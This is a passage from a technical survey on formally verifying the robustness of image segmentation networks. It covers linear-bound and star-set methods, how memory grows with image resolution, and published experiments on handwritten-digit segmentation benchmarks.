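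The hidden units may take more work than the output rows. The lines for a ReLU depend on its bounds l and u, and the verifier has to start a row for each hidden unit to compute those bounds by backward propagation. A layer with 64 channels at 64 × 84 pixels has 344,064 units, more than six times the number of output rows. Xu and colleagues therefore also use hybrids, which get the hidden bounds from intervals or from forward mode and run backward only from the output. *Towards Evaluating and Training Verifiably Robust Neural Networks* (2021) introduced another variant that reduces this work, with time and memory that grow linearly with the size of the network. The result for six-layer classifiers is a reason for caution about using intervals for the hidden bounds, since segmentation networks are usually deeper.

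In forward mode, computation grows with the perturbation dimension, as it does for star sets and zonotopes, rather than with the number of rows. If a single coefficient darkens the whole image, each value needs only two linear functions of one variable, and the number of pixels to verify has little effect on the computation. Backward mode takes less computation when many input pixels vary and only a few output pixels need to be verified. Verifying every pixel of an image whose pixels all vary takes a lot of computation in either mode.

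One way to reduce the number of rows is to merge them. For training, Xu and colleagues replaced the K margins with one quantity, the sum of exp(−margin) over the classes, and called this loss fusion. On a CIFAR-10 network, ordinary training used 4.4 GB of memory, linear bounds on the ten margins used 20.5 GB, and the fused version used 10.3 GB. I infer from their method that the same idea could give one row per pixel, or 5,376 rows for the digit image, because all of a pixel's margins are positive if its sum over the rival classes is below 1. This test would be stricter than necessary. A pixel with two rivals, each at a margin of 0.5, has a sum of 1.21 and would stay unknown although its label is safe.

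### Optimised slopes

The lower slope t is a free choice, and every value from 0 to 1 is sound. Suppose that a skip connection makes a pixel's margin equal to

0.3 + ReLU(x) − 0.5x

where x is a hidden value between −1 and 1. Replacing ReLU(x) by t·x gives 0.3 + (t − 0.5)x. With t = 0 or t = 1, the lower bound is −0.2 and the pixel is unknown. With t = 0.5, the x terms cancel and the bound is 0.3, which is also the true minimum.

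α-CROWN finds such slopes by gradient ascent. It raises the lower bound step by step, and the verifier can stop at any step because each intermediate bound is valid. α is the method's symbol for the slope.

The best slope can differ between margins, so α-CROWN stores separate slopes for each starting row. Vorobyov and Ilyushin found that these slopes, not the weights, take up most of the memory during a full α,β-CROWN run. For a six-layer digit classifier with 1.5 MB of weights, the slopes took about 1.5 GB. Slope memory grows with the number of starting rows, and a segmentation network has many. If 5% of the 344,064 units in the layer above are unstable, storing a separate slope for each of the 53,760 margins requires 925 million slopes, or 3.7 GB in single precision, for that layer alone.

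### Branch-and-bound

When the bound still fails to prove a margin positive, the verifier can split the problem and bound each part. *Complete Verification via Multi-Neuron Relaxation Guided Branch-and-Bound* (2022) describes the stopping rule for one margin. The margin is proved positive if every part has a positive lower bound, and any input with a negative margin is a counterexample.

Change the constant in the road example from 3.5 to 2.5. The true minimum of the margin is now 0.5, but the linear bound is 0.5 − a, which reaches −0.5. Optimising the slopes won't help, because the bound uses only upper lines. The verifier splits r₁ at zero:

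- Where a + b is negative, r₁ is zero. The margin is at least 1.5 − 0.5(a − b), which never falls below 0.5, so this part is proved.
- Where a + b is positive, r₁ equals a + b, and the bound still reaches −0.5. The verifier splits r₂ as well. The margin is then 2.5 − 2a in one half and 2.5 − a − b in the other, and both stay at or above 0.5.

Three parts are enough for the proof. The verifier could also have split the input range, and *Neural Network Verification with PyRAT* (2024) describes a tool that offers both kinds of split. Like exact star analysis, input splitting is practical only when few coefficients vary.

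A ReLU split adds a constraint that a plain linear bound does not use. In the skip example, the margin is 0.3 + 0.5x on the branch where x is positive. Minimizing this expression over the whole input set gives −0.2 at x = −1, which is outside that branch. *Beta-CROWN* (2021) introduced a way to use the constraint without an LP. The verifier subtracts a non-negative multiple of x from the margin, which cannot raise it where x is positive. Subtracting 0.5x improves the bound to 0.3. β-CROWN optimizes these multiples, called β values, together with the slopes by gradient ascent.

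α,β-CROWN combines these steps, and for ReLU networks it is complete if it has enough time and memory. It computes bounds for many parts at once on a graphics processor. According to Vorobyov and Ilyushin, the underlying library, auto_LiRPA, can process up to hundreds of thousands of parts in one pass. Larger batches need more memory. On the six-layer classifier, the peak was 212 MB for a batch of 512 parts and 1,537 MB for 4,096.

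### When thousands of pixels need a proof

The published accounts of branch-and-bound mostly concern one property of one classifier. MathWorks' *networkVerificationOptions* lists settings that make α,β-CROWN handle many margins more cheaply, all documented for classification networks:

- The verifier can process rival classes in batches, 32 at a time by default in α-CROWN, with a limit set by the memory of the graphics processor.
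- It can drop the classes that plain CROWN has already ruled out before it starts optimising slopes.
- It can share some slopes, which saves memory and loosens the bounds.
- It can treat convolutions as small patches rather than full matrices, which is more efficient but may not work for every architecture.

The following is an inference about how these settings would work for pixels. Batching transfers directly, because each row is computed the same way whether its margin belongs to another class or another pixel. With 32 rows per batch, the 53,760 margins of the digit image need 1,680 batches, and the 7.6 million of the street scene need 237,600. At one second per batch, the street scene would take 66 hours before any splitting. Dropping settled margins first should save much more computation in segmentation than in classification, since most pixels lie inside large regions where one class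 wins clearly.

Bounds on hidden units hold for a given network and perturbation set, so they can also be computed once and reused for every pixel. α-CROWN can tune these bounds to a particular margin, but sharing them gives up that improvement.

Sharing the splits is riskier. A shared tree splits the problem once for all pixels, and a pixel is robust only if its margins are positive in every part. If two distant pixels each need splits on eight ReLUs, with none in common, two separate trees have a total of at most 2 × 2⁸ = 512 parts, while a shared tree can have 2¹⁶ = 65,536. If both pixels need the same eight splits, a shared tree halves the number of parts. Grouping neighbouring pixels, which depend on mostly the same units, is probably the best compromise. In a U-Net, the bottom of the encoder affects the predictions for large parts of the image, so splits there could help verify many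 pixels.

For a classifier, one counterexample ends the search, whereas in segmentation one altered image settles every pixel whose label it changes. A single forward pass identifies all of these pixels. They are not robust, so the verifier should drop them and continue with the rest. It therefore makes sense to run a fast attack on many pixels before any branching. α,β-CROWN attacks before it verifies by default, but only for one label per image.

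The search can also stop once the score for the whole image is decided. If the user requires an RV of at least 90% on the digit image, at least 4,839 of its 5,376 pixels must be robust. The verifier can report success once it has proved that many pixels robust, or failure once attacks have changed the labels of 538 different pixels.

A benchmark in the 2022 competition avoids separate proofs by verifying a single count. Its U-Nets take a 31 × 47 image and the mask that the network originally produced, and return the number of pixels that still match the mask. The property requires this number to stay above 1,314 of the 1,457 pixels. Because there is only one output, backward propagation starts from one row instead of thousands. The property also limits how many labels can change in the same image, for which RV gives only an upper bound. But a proof does not identify which pixels are safe,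 and the verifier has to propagate bounds through the counting step, where a tiny change in a logit can change the count by one.

### Precision, cost and layers

| Family | Unstable ReLU | Work | What drives the cost up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | a range of constants | about two passes | network size only |
| Zonotopes | parallelogram | one pass per generator | varying pixels, unstable units |
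| Forward linear bounds | two lines | one column per varying input | varying pixels |
| Backward linear bounds | two lines | one row per margin, plus hidden bounds | output pixels, classes, hidden units |
| Star sets | triangle | one pass per generator, plus LPs | varying pixels, unstable units |

Evidence for the precision of linear bounds comes mostly from classifiers. Müller and colleagues describe a residual network that sorts images into 100 classes and has 286,820 ReLU units, roughly as many as a small segmentation network. It labels 53.2% of test images correctly, and 39.3% remain correct under attack with changes of up to 1/255. CROWN proves robustness for 29.9%, which leaves 9.4 percentage points undecided. But the developers trained this network partly to make CROWN's bounds tight, after finding that training against attacks alone produced networks they could not verify. The bounds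 are likely to be much looser on a segmentation network with ordinary training.

All of these families can handle any affine layer in principle, but each tool supports only the layers its developers have implemented. According to the 2022 report, VeriNet supports skip connections that add arrays, whereas those in a standard U-Net concatenate them. nnenum, which borrows the ImageStar method, passes its sets through any affine layer that the ONNX runtime can execute and converts max pooling into ReLUs. NNV has the most explicit support for segmentation, and its listed layers include max unpooling, transposed convolution and dilated convolution. α,β-CROWN accepts general networks with pooling and residual connections, although Stuart and Duggirala could not get it to run on their three-dimensional U-Net.

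The tested networks are fairly small. *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (2025) notes that the verification competitions include only simple segmentation networks with fewer than a million parameters. It also argues that formal methods either fail to scale or give vacuous bounds on large networks for high-resolution images. The paper proposes a competing kind of certificate, but the growth in rows and slopes supports its argument.

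### MathWorks' interface to α,β-CROWN

MATLAB has offered α,β-CROWN since release R2026a, through a support package for networks in ONNX or PyTorch format. According to MathWorks' *verifyNetworkRobustness*, the function takes a network file, lower and upper bounds on the input, a class label and the number of classes, and returns "verified", "violated" or "unproven" for each set of input bounds. It accepts one label per observation, so the documented interface doesn't support per-pixel labels. For ONNX and PyTorch networks, it also doesn't return the result for each rival class.

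VNN-LIB properties use the same interface. In MathWorks' *Verify VNN-COMP Benchmark for ACAS Xu Neural Networks Using α,β-CROWN*, a helper function supplies the input bounds for a standard aircraft property, and the call again takes those bounds, a label and the number of classes.

For networks in MATLAB's own format, the same function offers CROWN and α-CROWN. In these networks it supports ordinary convolutions but not dilated ones, and it supports addition layers, which allow skip connections that add arrays. It does not accept networks with more than one input or output. MathWorks warns that accumulated rounding errors can, in rare cases, leave the true output outside the computed bounds.

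A user could still verify a segmentation network one pixel at a time by adding a final layer that keeps only one pixel's logits, exporting the result as a classifier, and verifying it against that pixel's original label. MathWorks does not document this workaround. The digit image would need 5,376 exported networks and as many calls, which would take about an hour and a half at one second per call. Each call would also recompute hidden-layer bounds that the pixels could share. Specifying the margins of many pixels directly in α,β-CROWN, outside the MATLAB interface, would avoid that repetition.

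## Why memory grows with image resolution

Star sets and linear bounds can keep a pixel's margins tight because they record how each value in a layer depends on each part of the perturbation. When every pixel may change, that record has an entry for each pair of an input value and a layer value. Raising the image resolution increases the number of both, so the record takes more memory.

### The size of a star set

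A dense star set stores every entry of its centre and generators, including the zeros. In single precision each number takes 4 bytes, so a star set with m generators in a layer of n values takes

memory = 4 · n · (m + 1) bytes

The 1 is for the centre. If every input value varies independently, m starts at h·w·nc. The output layer has n = h·w·L logits, so the set there takes about

4 · nc · L · (h·w)² bytes

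The table applies this to three networks whose output sizes come from NNV's segmentation tutorial. The input images are assumed to be greyscale for the first two and colour for the third.

| Image and classes | Generators | Output values | Star set | Intervals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 × 84, 11 classes | 5,376 | 59,136 | 1.3 GB | 0.5 MB |
| 512 × 512, one score per pixel | 262,144 | 262,144 | 275 GB | 2 MB |
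| 720 × 960, 12 classes | 2,073,600 | 8,294,400 | 69 TB | 66 MB |

Doubling the height and width of an image gives four times as many generators, each four times as large, so the memory for the star set grows by a factor of 16. Intervals take two numbers per value no matter how many inputs vary, so their memory grows by a factor of 4.

Allowing only five pixels of the 64 × 84 image to change shrinks the same network's output star set from 1.3 GB to 1.4 MB. A high perturbation dimension can exhaust memory even on a small network, as Hashemi and colleagues found when they ran NNV on small ReLU networks that stood in for larger ones.

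Tumlin and colleagues ran their 2026 evaluation on a computer with 64 GB of main memory and a graphics card with 32 GB. With 11 classes and a greyscale image, the output star set alone would fill the graphics card's memory at about 164 × 164 pixels.

### Wider layers and extra generators

The output layer is usually one of the smaller full-resolution layers in a segmentation network. A U-Net has its largest array just after the last skip connection, where it concatenates 64 encoder channels with 64 decoder channels. For the 64 × 84 image, this array has 688,128 values, and 5,376 generators of that size take 14.8 GB. On the 32 GB card, this layer alone limits a grey image to about 88 × 88 pixels. The verifier also needs memory for the layer's input while it computes the output, and for the encoder sets it stores for the skip connections.

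These figures leave out the generator that each unstable ReLU adds, which dense storage keeps as a full array although it starts with a single non-zero entry. If the ReLU layers so far have s₁, s₂, …, s_k unstable units, the number of generators is

m = m₀ + s₁ + s₂ + … + s_k

where m₀ is the perturbation dimension. To see how fast this grows, take the first two layers of a U-Net on the 64 × 84 image. Each has 64 channels, so a generator takes 1.4 MB. Suppose that 5% of the units that the attack can reach are unstable.

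| Stage | Every pixel varies | Five pixels vary |
|---|---|---|
| Before the first ReLU | 5,376 generators, 7.4 GB | 5 generators, 7 MB |
| After one ReLU layer | 22,579 generators, 31 GB | 149 generators, 205 MB |
| After two ReLU layers | 39,782 generators, 55 GB | 549 generators, 756 MB |

In the last column, the first 3 × 3 convolution spreads each changed pixel over nine positions in 64 channels. Five pixels that are far apart therefore affect 2,880 units after the first convolution and 8,000 after the second. The small attack needs about a thousandth of the memory of the full one at the start, and about a seventieth two layers later.

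*Verification of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Using ImageStars* gives a similar calculation for the image classifier VGG19. If 100 units in the first ReLU layer are unstable, the next convolution receives 100 generators, each with 224 × 224 × 64 values, which together take about 2.4 GB in double precision. The paper concludes that approximate analysis does not necessarily use less memory than exact analysis, even though it keeps only one set.

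Actual generator counts are available for VGG16, a slightly shallower classifier. In *StarV*, Tran, Choi and colleagues attacked between 200 and 3,000 pixels of one image. The output set had 358 generators for 200 attacked pixels and 4,871 for 3,000. If each attacked pixel started with one generator, the ReLU and pooling layers added 158 and 1,871. These increases are small for a network with millions of units, but each pixel could change by only 0.001/255, a thousandth of a grey level. With a larger ε, many more units would be unstable.

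The constraint matrix P takes additional memory, and its size does not depend on the size of the layer. After one ReLU layer with every pixel varying, the example has 22,579 coefficients and 62,361 constraints, which take 5.6 GB if the verifier stores the matrix densely. After two layers, the dense matrix takes 18 GB. Most of its entries are zero, so a sparse format uses much less memory, but the solver still needs the constraints for each LP. Bounding the 17,203 unstable units of one layer requires 34,406 LPs, and solving several at once may require several copies of the matrix.

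### The same product in backward propagation

A backward bound on the 64 × 84 network starts with 53,760 rows. At the input, these rows form a table of 53,760 × 5,376 numbers, which takes 1.2 GB. The corresponding table for the street scene takes 63 TB. These figures are close to those for the star sets because both tables describe how the outputs depend on the inputs, but the backward table has L − 1 rows per pixel instead of L.

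A star set's memory at a hidden layer depends on how many inputs vary, whereas the memory for backward bounds depends on how many outputs the verifier bounds. At a full-resolution layer with 64 channels, the 53,760 rows that bound the outputs take 74 GB. The rows that bound hidden units can take more. Bounding the 344,064 units of one such layer in terms of the previous layer takes 474 GB if the verifier keeps every row in full. Limiting the attack to five pixels does not shrink these tables unless the verifier also drops the units that the attack cannot reach. In the StarV comparison, DeepPoly ran out of memory on VGG16 with only 200 attacked pixels.

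### Changing fewer pixels, or using a smaller image

The simplest remedy is to let fewer input values vary, which reduces the number of starting generators in proportion but weakens the claim. A proof for five chosen pixels covers only those five, and an attacker could choose five pixels from a 64 × 84 image in about 3.7 × 10¹⁶ ways. When the perturbation can have only a few dimensions, it is often better to use one coefficient that darkens the whole scan, because it represents a change that can affect every pixel at once.

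Another option is to verify at a lower resolution. At 90 × 120 pixels, the star set at the output of the street-scene network would take 17 GB instead of 69 TB. If the deployed system shrinks each camera image by averaging blocks of 8 × 8 pixels, the result also covers attacks on the original image. When every original pixel can change by up to ε, each average can also change by up to ε, independently of the others, so the set of small images is exact. However, the network may miss small objects entirely, such as a pedestrian who covers 8 × 16 pixels in the original image and only two in the small one.

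### Storing only the entries that can be non-zero

Convolutions are local, so in the early layers most entries in a generator, or in a row of backward coefficients, are zero. How many layers this lasts depends on the receptive field, the part of the input image that a value depends on. The next table shows how the receptive field changes through a standard U-Net, for values near the middle of the image.

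| Position in the network | Receptive field | Share of a 64 × 84 image | Share of a 512 × 512 image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder level 1 | 5 × 5 | 0.5% | 0.01% |
| Encoder level 2 | 14 × 14 | 4% | 0.07% |
| Encoder level 3 | 32 × 32 | 19% | 0.4% |
| Encoder level 4 | 68 × 68 | 81% | 2% |
| Bottom | 140 × 140 | 100% | 7% |
| Output pixel | up to 204 × 204 | 100% | 16% |

The output of the 64 × 84 network has no zeros for sparse storage to skip. At 512 × 512, sparse storage could cut 275 GB to about 44 GB, or to about 88 GB if the verifier also stores each number's position. At 720 × 960, a smaller share of the numbers is nonzero, about 6%, but 6% of 69 TB is still about 4 TB.

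Tran, Choi and colleagues store star sets this way. They flatten each generator image into a column of a sparse matrix and shift the stored indices so that convolution and average pooling can work on the flattened form. On VGG16 with 20 attacked pixels, the sparse set needed at most 39 MB and the dense one 0.59 GB. The sparse version finished all four larger attacks, taking 11 minutes for 200 pixels and just over two hours for 3,000, while the dense version ran out of memory on all four, on a computer with 126 GB. By the formula above, 358 generators at VGG16's largest layers should take only about 5 GB, so working copies and other arrays must have used the rest. The formula is therefore a lower limit on the memory a tool will need.

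Sparse storage represents the same set, so it does not change the verdicts, but it can be slower when the sets are small. On the largest of three digit classifiers, under the mildest attack, verification took 0.19 seconds with dense storage and 0.53 seconds with sparse storage.

*Scaling Polyhedral Neural Network Verification on GPUs* (2020) describes a similar memory saving for backward bounds. For each neuron, its method stores coefficients only for the earlier neurons it depends on (the "dependence set"). It packs these into a compact dense matrix, because graphics processors multiply dense matrices quickly. For a layer with 344,064 units, going back through two 3 × 3 convolutions requires coefficients for 25 positions in 64 channels per row, so the matrix takes 2.2 GB instead of 474 GB. In a residual network, the dependence set includes neurons from both branches. The same rule would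 apply to a U-Net, where the dependence set through the skip connection would stay small and the one through the bottom of the encoder would account for most of the memory.

α,β-CROWN has this feature too. The release notes of its bound library, auto_LiRPA, date a memory-efficient version of backward bounds for convolutions to October 2020. It is the patch setting that MathWorks lists, which is on by default.

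The published tests of these techniques are mostly on classifiers. StarV lists segmentation networks and transposed and dilated convolutions as supported, but its experiments with sparse image sets use digit classifiers and VGG16. The large models mentioned in auto_LiRPA's notes are for CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet and ImageNet, which are classification datasets. The U-Nets in the 2022 verification competition took images of 31 × 47 pixels, for which a dense input-to-output matrix takes only 8.5 MB per pair of channels. These images are too small to show whether patches keep a full-size segmentation network within memory.

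### Working in batches

Computing 32 rows at a time also saves memory in backward propagation, because the verifier can discard each batch's coefficients once it has the bounds. For a layer of 344,064 values, this reduces the memory for coefficients from 74 GB to 44 MB. The bounds are just as precise but take longer to compute. Bounding the hidden units of one such layer takes 10,752 batches, or three hours at one second per batch. For a 512 × 512 image, the same layer has 16.8 million units and would take six days at the same rate.

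Star sets benefit less. The verifier can do the final check one pixel at a time, because the last 1 × 1 convolution uses only that pixel's 64 channels. This avoids storing the 1.3 GB set of logits, but the verifier still has to store the much larger set in the previous layer. It cannot easily split the generators into batches in earlier layers, because l and u for a ReLU unit depend on all of them.

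If the verifier also optimises the slopes, it needs more memory to store them. auto_LiRPA's *Bound Options* describes a setting that makes all neurons in a layer share one set of slopes when the verifier bounds them. For 344,064 neurons and 17,203 unstable units in an earlier layer, separate slopes would take 23.7 GB, and shared ones 69 KB. The documentation recommends the setting for very large models but warns that it makes the bounds slightly looser. By default, the setting is off and the library optimises only the bounds of the last layer.

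### Intervals in some layers

A verifier can also use intervals for part of the network, as auto_LiRPA's hybrid of interval and backward bounds does. The bounds on a layer of 344,064 units then take 2.8 MB, and the verifier does not need the 474 GB table. However, the bounds get looser with depth, as they did in the six-layer digit classifier.

With star sets, switching to intervals saves memory only if the verifier does it at the end of the analysis. If it switches earlier, it can continue with star sets only by giving each varying value its own new generator. At a 64-channel layer of the 64 × 84 network, that would mean up to 344,064 generators instead of the original 5,376. Even at the bottom of the U-Net, where the array has only 4 × 5 positions, the 1,024 channels hold about 20,000 values. Switching at the end also loses the dependence between logits, which is necessary for a tight margin.

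A milder version discards only some of the dependence. For recurrent networks, StarV can remove older coefficients from a star set based on how many layers ago they arose. Of the StarV settings tested on two networks for handwritten digits, the strongest reduction combined with estimated ranges proved the fewest cases.

### Cropping to the receptive field

If a pixel's logits depend only on part of the image, the verifier can crop the image to that part and analyse the crop instead. The crop gives that pixel exactly the same logits as the full network if it is aligned with the pooling grid and padded with zeros only where the original image ends. A crop shifted one pixel to the right of an aligned position would pool different pairs of pixels. Cropping loses no precision when pixels vary independently, because the pixels outside the crop have no effect on those logits.

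Cropping works well for a shallow network. In the three dilated convolutions described earlier, with factors 1, 2 and 4, each output depends on 15 × 15 pixels. For a colour image and 64 channels, the star set of one crop takes at most 39 MB, whatever the size of the full image. Without cropping, the same layer on the 720 × 960 image would need 367 TB. The verifier would have to analyse 691,200 crops, one per output pixel, with much repeated computation. It could instead crop for blocks of 32 × 32 output pixels. Each block needs a region of 46 × 46 pixels and up to 3.4 GB, and 690 blocks cover the image. These memory figures exclude the generators added by unstable ReLUs.

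U-Nets are hard to verify even with cropping. On the 64 × 84 image, every output pixel depends on the whole input, so cropping is impossible. On the 512 × 512 image, the crop for one output pixel is 204 × 204 pixels, or 41,616 input values. At the first encoder level, its star set takes 443 GB, 40 times less than the 17.6 TB for the full image but still too much for an ordinary computer. Some segmentation networks gather context with a layer that averages over the whole image, which rules out cropping at any resolution.

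Backward propagation needs less memory on the same crop. A batch of 32 rows at the first encoder level takes 341 MB, and patch-wise storage limits the rows to the receptive field without cropping the image. This may be why neither NNV's tutorial nor auto_LiRPA's list of algorithms includes cropping as a separate option.

One could also split the U-Net itself. The last decoder level computes a pixel's logits from 9 × 9 input pixels, which reach it through the skip connection, and from 3 × 3 positions with 128 channels in the decoder level below. If the verifier already has an interval for each of those 1,152 decoder values, it can treat them as independent inputs. The star set for the remaining layers then starts with 1,233 generators and takes about 16 MB for a grey image of any size.

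The result is sound, but the verifier must first compute the intervals. Interval propagation would have to pass through 19 convolutional layers, and the resulting intervals would probably be too wide to prove anything. Backward bounds computed in batches would be tighter but much slower. With either method, the cut treats the decoder values as independent of one another and of the skip connection, so changes that cancel in the real network no longer cancel in the analysis. Renaming coefficients causes the same loss when a verifier joins two star sets.

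## Experiments on handwritten-digit images

Because memory use grows quickly with resolution, the first experiments on segmentation networks used very small images. Tran and colleagues used two datasets of handwritten digits in 2021, and two 2023 studies reused those datasets and some of the networks.

### Two datasets and eight networks

MNIST consists of 28 × 28 grey images of single handwritten digits. For segmentation, a mask labels each pixel as background or as part of a particular digit. M2NIST places up to three digits side by side, without overlap, on a 64 × 84 canvas, which has about seven times as many pixels as an MNIST image. Pal and colleagues split each dataset into 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images. They point out that the digits are well separated, with little clutter or occlusion, so the task is much easier than segmenting a street scene.

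Their benchmark has eight networks, five of which come from the study by Tran and colleagues. Some are fully convolutional and keep the image at full size throughout. The others are encoder-decoder networks with pooling and transposed convolutions. The layer counts below include the input, the softmax and the final labelling step.

| Network | Convolutions | Pooling | Transposed convolutions | ReLU layers | Pixels labelled correctly | Mean IoU |
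|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 16 layers | 9 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 96.93% | 0.838 |
| MNIST, 21 layers, no pooling | 12 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 96.88% | 0.834 |
| MNIST, 21 layers, pooling | 7 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 97.28% | 0.868 |
| M2NIST, 16 layers | 7 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 96.61% | 0.621 |
| M2NIST, 22 layers, from 2021 | 7 | 2 | 2 | 8 | 98.03% | 0.750 |
| M2NIST, 22 layers, from 2023 | 7 | 2 | 2 | 8 | 97.97% | 0.750 |
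| M2NIST, 24 layers, no pooling | 11 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 97.86% | 0.727 |
| M2NIST, 24 layers, pooling | 9 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 97.07% | 0.832 |

Pal and colleagues list the scores by network name, and most names include the number of layers. Two of the M2NIST names do not, so the scores of the 16-layer network and the older 22-layer network could in principle be swapped. The later M2NIST results fit the order in the table.

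The 16-layer M2NIST network is unusual because it has three average pooling layers and no later layer that enlarges the array, yet it returns a label for all 64 × 84 pixels. Its pooling layers must therefore move one pixel at a time and smooth the array without shrinking it.

The share of correctly labelled pixels is a weak measure here because most of each image is background, so labelling every pixel as background would score well. Mean IoU counts every class equally and can rank the networks differently. The 24-layer M2NIST network with pooling has the best mean IoU of the five (0.832), but the second-lowest share of correct pixels and the second-lowest IoU when classes are weighted by size. It is probably better than the others on the digits and worse on the background.

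### One to five darker pixels on MNIST

Pal and colleagues used approx-star to verify the three MNIST networks on 100 random images. In each image they darkened at most one, two, three, four or five bright pixels by one grey level.

They give the strength of the attack only as ε = 1. If the coefficient were fixed at 1, the perturbation set would be a single darkened image, no ReLU would be unstable, and approx-star would decide every pixel. But their plot appears to include undecided pixels, so the coefficient presumably ranges from 0 to 1, as in their 4 × 4 example.

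The average RV stayed above 99.98% for all three networks. At the lowest point of the plotted range, an average of 0.12 pixels per image remained undecided, or 12 of the 78,400 pixels in all 100 images. RV and robust IoU fell steadily as the attack covered more pixels. Robustness sensitivity, the number of undecided or non-robust pixels per attacked pixel, stayed between about 0.01 and 0.03 without a clear trend. Pal and colleagues attribute this to the interplay between the attack and the network. A simpler explanation is that a dozen pixels are too few for a stable ratio, since adding or removing one changes it by about 8%.

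Robust IoU fell further than RV, to between 0.97 and 1. The fall may come mostly from how robust IoU counts undecided pixels. If "undecided" counts as its own class, a single such pixel lowers an image's score from 1 to about 0.67. If eight of 100 images each had one, the average would fall to 0.973. If the undecided pixels were instead just missing from the verified map, a dozen of them would lower the average by only about 0.001.

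The same plot suggests that Pal and colleagues measured robust IoU against the network's own prediction, not the ground truth. The networks' mean IoU against the ground truth is between 0.83 and 0.87 on ordinary test data, so a robust IoU above 0.97 is hard to explain otherwise.

The paper contains no verification results for the five M2NIST networks. Pal revisits the benchmark in a later chapter of a 2024 dissertation and again lists a plot of robustness scores only for the MNIST networks.

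### What one grey level can test

One could object that this perturbation is too small to matter, since one grey level is 0.4% of the brightness range. An ordinary image file stores whole grey levels, so each attacked pixel has two possible values, and five pixels give at most 32 images. Running the network on all of them would give an exact answer. The proof also covers fractional grey values, but those occur only if some step between the camera and the network produces them.

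A small, fixed change in brightness is a reasonable choice for studying scale. It leaves few ReLUs unstable, so as the attack covers more pixels, time and memory grow mainly because of the perturbation dimension and the size of the network, rather than loose approximation. But such a study needs running times or memory use, and the plot by Pal and colleagues shows neither. Five pixels is also a short range for this purpose, since an MNIST image has 784.

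Pal and colleagues intended the networks as a benchmark for competitions, and users can make the problem harder by changing ε or the brightness threshold d. But at the published setting, the benchmark could hardly rank verifiers or networks, because a perfect verifier could beat approx-star by at most a dozen pixels in 100 images, and the three networks differ by no more than that.

An RV near 100% under this attack proves that the labels of nearly all pixels are stable for these images and these attacked pixels. It also shows that approx-star lost almost no precision, because the exact RV lies between the computed value and 100%. This is a useful check that the analysis handles pooling and transposed convolutions without much over-approximation.

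The result for a change of one grey level is poor evidence about larger perturbations. Such a small change produces few unstable ReLUs, so high precision here may not hold for a change of ten. Also, most pixels of an MNIST image are background. These pixels probably have wide margins, and the attack may not affect the logits of those far from the darkened pixels, so they would raise RV even for a fragile network.

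### A brightening attack on M2NIST

*NNV 2.0* (Manzanas Lopez, Choi and colleagues, 2023) verified two of the M2NIST networks from the study by Tran and colleagues, using one random image and an attack that brightens 150 random pixels. One network uses dilated convolutions and the other uses transposed convolutions, and both have average pooling. They match the 16-layer network and the older 22-layer network in the table above. The verification ran on a desktop computer with 12 processor cores and 64 GB of memory.

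| | Dilated | Transposed |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU layers | 3 | 8 |
| Robustness value | 97.2% | 98.14% |
| Robustness sensitivity | 3.04 | 2 |
| Robust IoU | 57.8% | 72.8% |
| Time | 54.52 s | 7.15 s |

The published RV and sensitivity scores do not fit an attack on 150 pixels. An RV of 98.14% leaves 100 of the 5,376 pixels without a proof, and dividing by 150 attacked pixels gives a sensitivity of 0.67, but the published value is 2. For the dilated network, an RV of 97.2% leaves about 152 pixels, which gives 1.0 instead of 3.04. Both published sensitivities are correct if the attack changed 50 pixels. Perhaps only a third of the 150 selected pixels met the condition for brightening, or one of the numbers in the paper is wrong.

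Even with 50 pixels, this experiment is a more serious test than the one on MNIST. If each pixel can vary independently and has two possible values, the set contains 2⁵⁰ images, about 10¹⁵, which is too many to check one by one. Manzanas Lopez and colleagues do not state how much the pixels brighten or whether they do so independently. If one coefficient controls them all, the set is only a line of images.

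On MNIST, each attacked pixel left at most about 0.03 output pixels undecided. Here it left two or three, about a hundred times as many. The two experiments use different attacks, networks and image sizes, so the comparison does not isolate a single cause, but it suggests that the near-perfect MNIST scores depend on how mild that attack is.

An RV of 97% or 98% also looks better than it is. A handwritten digit in these datasets covers very roughly 100 to 150 pixels, so three digits cover 300 to 450. If the 100 to 152 pixels without a proof all lie on the digits, between a fifth and a half of the digit area is unproved, though some probably lie on the background just outside the edges. A map of the undecided pixels would be more informative than the single percentage.

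The networks' RV differed by one percentage point on a single image, and the difference could reverse on another. The difference in time is larger, with the dilated network taking 7.6 times as long, but it also comes from a single run.

### Which design choices make verification easier

Tran and colleagues concluded that average pooling, transposed convolution and few ReLU layers produce networks that are accurate, more robust and easier to verify. This fits how star sets behave at these layers. It is less clear whether the experiments separate the effects of the three factors. The layer lists of the eight benchmark networks, five of which are theirs, allow a partial check.

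To isolate a factor, one would need two networks that differ only in that factor. The benchmark has a few near misses:

- The two 21-layer MNIST networks both have three ReLU layers, but one has pooling and transposed convolutions and the other has neither. These two choices always arrive together here, because a network that shrinks its input has to enlarge it again. The network with pooling also has five fewer ordinary convolutions.
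- The 16-layer MNIST network has one ReLU layer fewer than the 21-layer network without pooling. It also has three fewer convolutions and one batch normalisation layer fewer.
- The 24-layer M2NIST network with pooling has half as many ReLU layers as the 22-layer networks. It also has two more convolutions, and four batch normalisation layers where they have none.

None of the eight networks appears to use max pooling, so experiments on them cannot test the advice to replace max pooling with average pooling. The behavior of star sets at a max pooling layer is better evidence on whether to follow that advice.

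Taken alone, the advice on ReLU layers does not fit the M2NIST result. The transposed network has eight ReLU layers and the dilated one has three, yet the transposed network was faster to verify and had more robust pixels. The number of layers is a crude measure, because the number of unstable units is what matters, and an encoder-decoder network applies some of its ReLUs to smaller arrays. But if each pooling layer halves the height and width, the transposed network still has 20,832 ReLU units per channel, against 16,128 in the dilated network. In that case, the smaller arrays do not explain the difference unless the transposed network also has fewer channels.

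Other explanations are possible. In the dilated network, every generator stays at full resolution in every layer, which makes each step slower. Dilated kernels also spread a changed pixel over a wide area, which could make more units unstable. In the transposed network, pooling averages a changed pixel with its neighbours before the later ReLUs, which makes the change smaller. The training runs may also have left the networks with different margins. Choosing between these explanations would require knowing the number of unstable units in each layer.

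The two 22-layer M2NIST networks could help with the last possibility, because their layer lists are identical and their mean IoUs differ by less than 0.001. If verifying both on the same images gave clearly different RVs or times, that would show how much variation comes from training alone, and any difference between architectures would have to exceed that variation. Pal and colleagues do not report this comparison.

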